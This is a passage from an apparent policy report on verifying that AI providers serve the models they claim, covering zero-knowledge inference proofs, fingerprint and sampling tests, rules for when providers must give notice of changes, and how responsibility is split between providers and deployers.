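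Karvonen and colleagues also describe a test that needs no fingerprint. The provider and checker use the same random seed, so they should choose nearly the same tokens, and in practice over 98% match. The test detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens and adds no overhead for the provider, but it also requires a trusted copy of the model.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a provider prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that it has values satisfying all of them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the checker's random challenges would expose a false proof with overwhelming probability. The proofs take a lot of computation because they must account for every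 intermediate value, using exact arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for generating proofs of inference, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists two reasons for wanting such proofs, secret substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a reply took about 72 times as much computing per chip as serving it, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

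*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system that covers every token of a reply, whereas FlashProve checks one token by default. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, so it suits open-weight models.

The company would need proofs for only a sample of answers. Suppose it uses an open model and each request has about 4,096 tokens. Each evening it picks 10 of the day's 1,000 answers at random and asks the host to prove them, for 64 cents in total. If the host had used another model for a fifth of the answers, the company would have an 89% chance of picking at least one answer from the other model. Cai and colleagues found that a statistical test on text did no better than chance at detecting a mixture like this.

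Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version behaves slightly differently from the ordinary one. In Solberg's tests on one model, the two versions differed in their most likely next token at about 14% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and deployers would have to fit their recalibration maps to it.

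Song's design avoids this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation. Its commitment covers the weights, numerical precision and hidden system prompts, so editing a prompt would require a new commitment, and deployers would see that something had changed without seeing the prompt. But with the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation or the tokens wrong and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The design doesn't yet cover separate safety filters. Proofs are also slow, with one taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

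| Technique | Cost to the provider | What the checker needs | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | 1–8% of throughput if well configured, and up to 30% more delay | The chip's signed statement | The chip's maker |
| Activation fingerprints | 5–20 bytes per token | The weights and a chip to run them | Its copy of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 41–94 times the computing | The commitment, the proof and up to a minute of computing | The cryptography |

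For most silent updates, a simpler measure would probably be enough. The provider could return a code with every answer, computed from the weights, precision, system prompt, filters and serving software. Song rejects signed receipts because the party under suspicion writes them, which is a good objection if the provider is cheating. But the providers behind the best-known updates misjudged a change or didn't know about a bug, and were not hiding a cheaper model. An honest provider's code would reveal any change to the configuration, and a false code would give a deployer evidence in a later dispute. None of these researchers proposes requiring this code first and stronger proof only where cheating is a realistic worry. This report infers that approach from the relative burden of the two measures.

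### What should trigger a notice?

Chauvin wants providers to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure, including small ones, so that users can check their own applications. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- **Component:** If the provider changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule or similar part, it records the change in a log within a fixed period.
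- **Drift:** If outputs on a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, it updates the model's documentation.
- **Capability:** If benchmark scores or refusals change substantially, or the model gains a dangerous ability, it repeats the full safety evaluation.

They leave the exact thresholds to later negotiation. The table applies each kind of trigger on its own to three ordinary updates.

| Trigger | Security patch that tightens a filter | Lower numerical precision | New system prompt |
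|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Abraham and Bucknall's listed components | Notice | No notice, because they class precision as part of the model | Notice |
| Measured effect above a threshold | Only if the test prompts include enough requests that the filter now blocks | Only if the test measures what got worse | Only if the test measures what changed |

A disclosure trigger based on measured effects depends on choosing the right measurement. An accuracy threshold would miss a new system prompt containing a warning about overconfidence like Hsiao's, even though the change would invalidate every recalibration map fitted to the old percentages. A threshold on how far the text shifts would also be unreliable, because the size of a shift is a poor predictor of the harm.

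A list of changes that must be disclosed is easier to apply than a rule based on expected effects, because the provider doesn't have to predict them. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle, so a rule that relied on its judgement would have excused it from giving notice. The list should include changes to weights and numerical precision. Together AI already publishes the precision of each model it hosts, which shows that disclosing it is practical, although the other six hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample don't.

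Even a longer list would miss some serving faults, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025. The best rule may therefore combine all three approaches. Any change would alter the code returned with each answer. A listed change would also require a log entry. A measured effect above a threshold, including an effect on calibration, would require advance notice and an overlap period. Abraham and Bucknall also match different triggers to different duties, but this combination is an inference.

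### Objections and replies

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist such rules because they raise costs, invite audits and reduce flexibility. Providers also have better arguments.

Providers should make urgent safety fixes without advance notice. Suppose a provider learns that a new trick gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A week's notice would leave the hole open for a week, and better calibration of billing codes can't justify that. The provider should still publish the time of the change as soon as it makes the fix and explain the change later, because a 72-hour delay in giving notice would let about 200 extra wrong answers reach the company's customers.

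Detailed notices can help attackers, because a notice that a filter has become stricter can reveal where the weaker one is still running. Anthropic's August 2026 notice about its biology filter revealed that the weaker version was still running on three other companies' clouds. Deployers rarely need such detail. They could run an audit after a notice that gave only the model, the time and the words "safety filter changed". The provider could report the rest confidentially to a regulator, as the EU's code already requires for some models. But deployers would then have to test everything instead of only the affected questions.

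**A machine-readable log suits frequent changes better than email.** A large provider may alter its servers many times a day, and an engineer who receives hundreds of harmless notices is likely to miss the one that matters. Software can read every log entry and rerun the audit set only after a relevant change. Notices about hosted open models might also be fairly rare, since Chauvin and colleagues detected only about one change per endpoint per year at the companies that mainly host them.

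Providers should be obliged to tell customers when a model has changed, but not to guarantee calibration for every task. A provider with a million customers can't know whether an update has made confidence estimates less reliable for discharge letters in Boston, and a good result on its public test might even reassure a hospital that should be worried. Customers can test their own uses once they know about the update.

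Providers also can't disclose faults they haven't noticed, so customers need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that ban benchmarking, or that restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest, perhaps limited to non-commercial work. That limit would exclude the company with the 0.90 threshold, so the protection should also cover customers who audit a model for their own use.

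### Who is responsible for what?

All of these proposals depend on both the provider and the deployer, because only the provider knows that it has changed something and only the deployer knows the task and holds the labels. Chauvin implies the same split when he asks providers to disclose changes so that users can verify their own applications. Abraham and Bucknall would also have providers repeat safety evaluations after large changes. Cai and colleagues want more transparency from providers and better auditing tools for users.

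For confidence scores, a fair division would make the provider responsible for giving the date and kind of each change, keeping the old version available for a while, and publishing general calibration results. The deployer would be responsible for saving its scores, maintaining an audit set, and retesting before it relies on the new version. This division is an inference too, and it gives different answers in different cases:

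- If the provider announces an update and the hospital keeps its old threshold without retesting, the hospital is mainly at fault.
- If the provider changes a pinned model and says nothing, the provider is mainly at fault, even if a careful hospital could have detected the change.
- If a bug surprises both of them, the provider should give notice as soon as it knows, and the hospital's random checks should limit the harm in the meantime.

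Many hospitals buy a product from a vendor that uses another company's model. If the model provider has to notify only the vendor, the hospital may not learn that the model has changed. Only the hospital has the labels needed to check the confidence scores, so the vendor should have to pass each notice on. The vendor should also announce its own changes, because a new prompt can invalidate a confidence threshold just as easily as a new model can.
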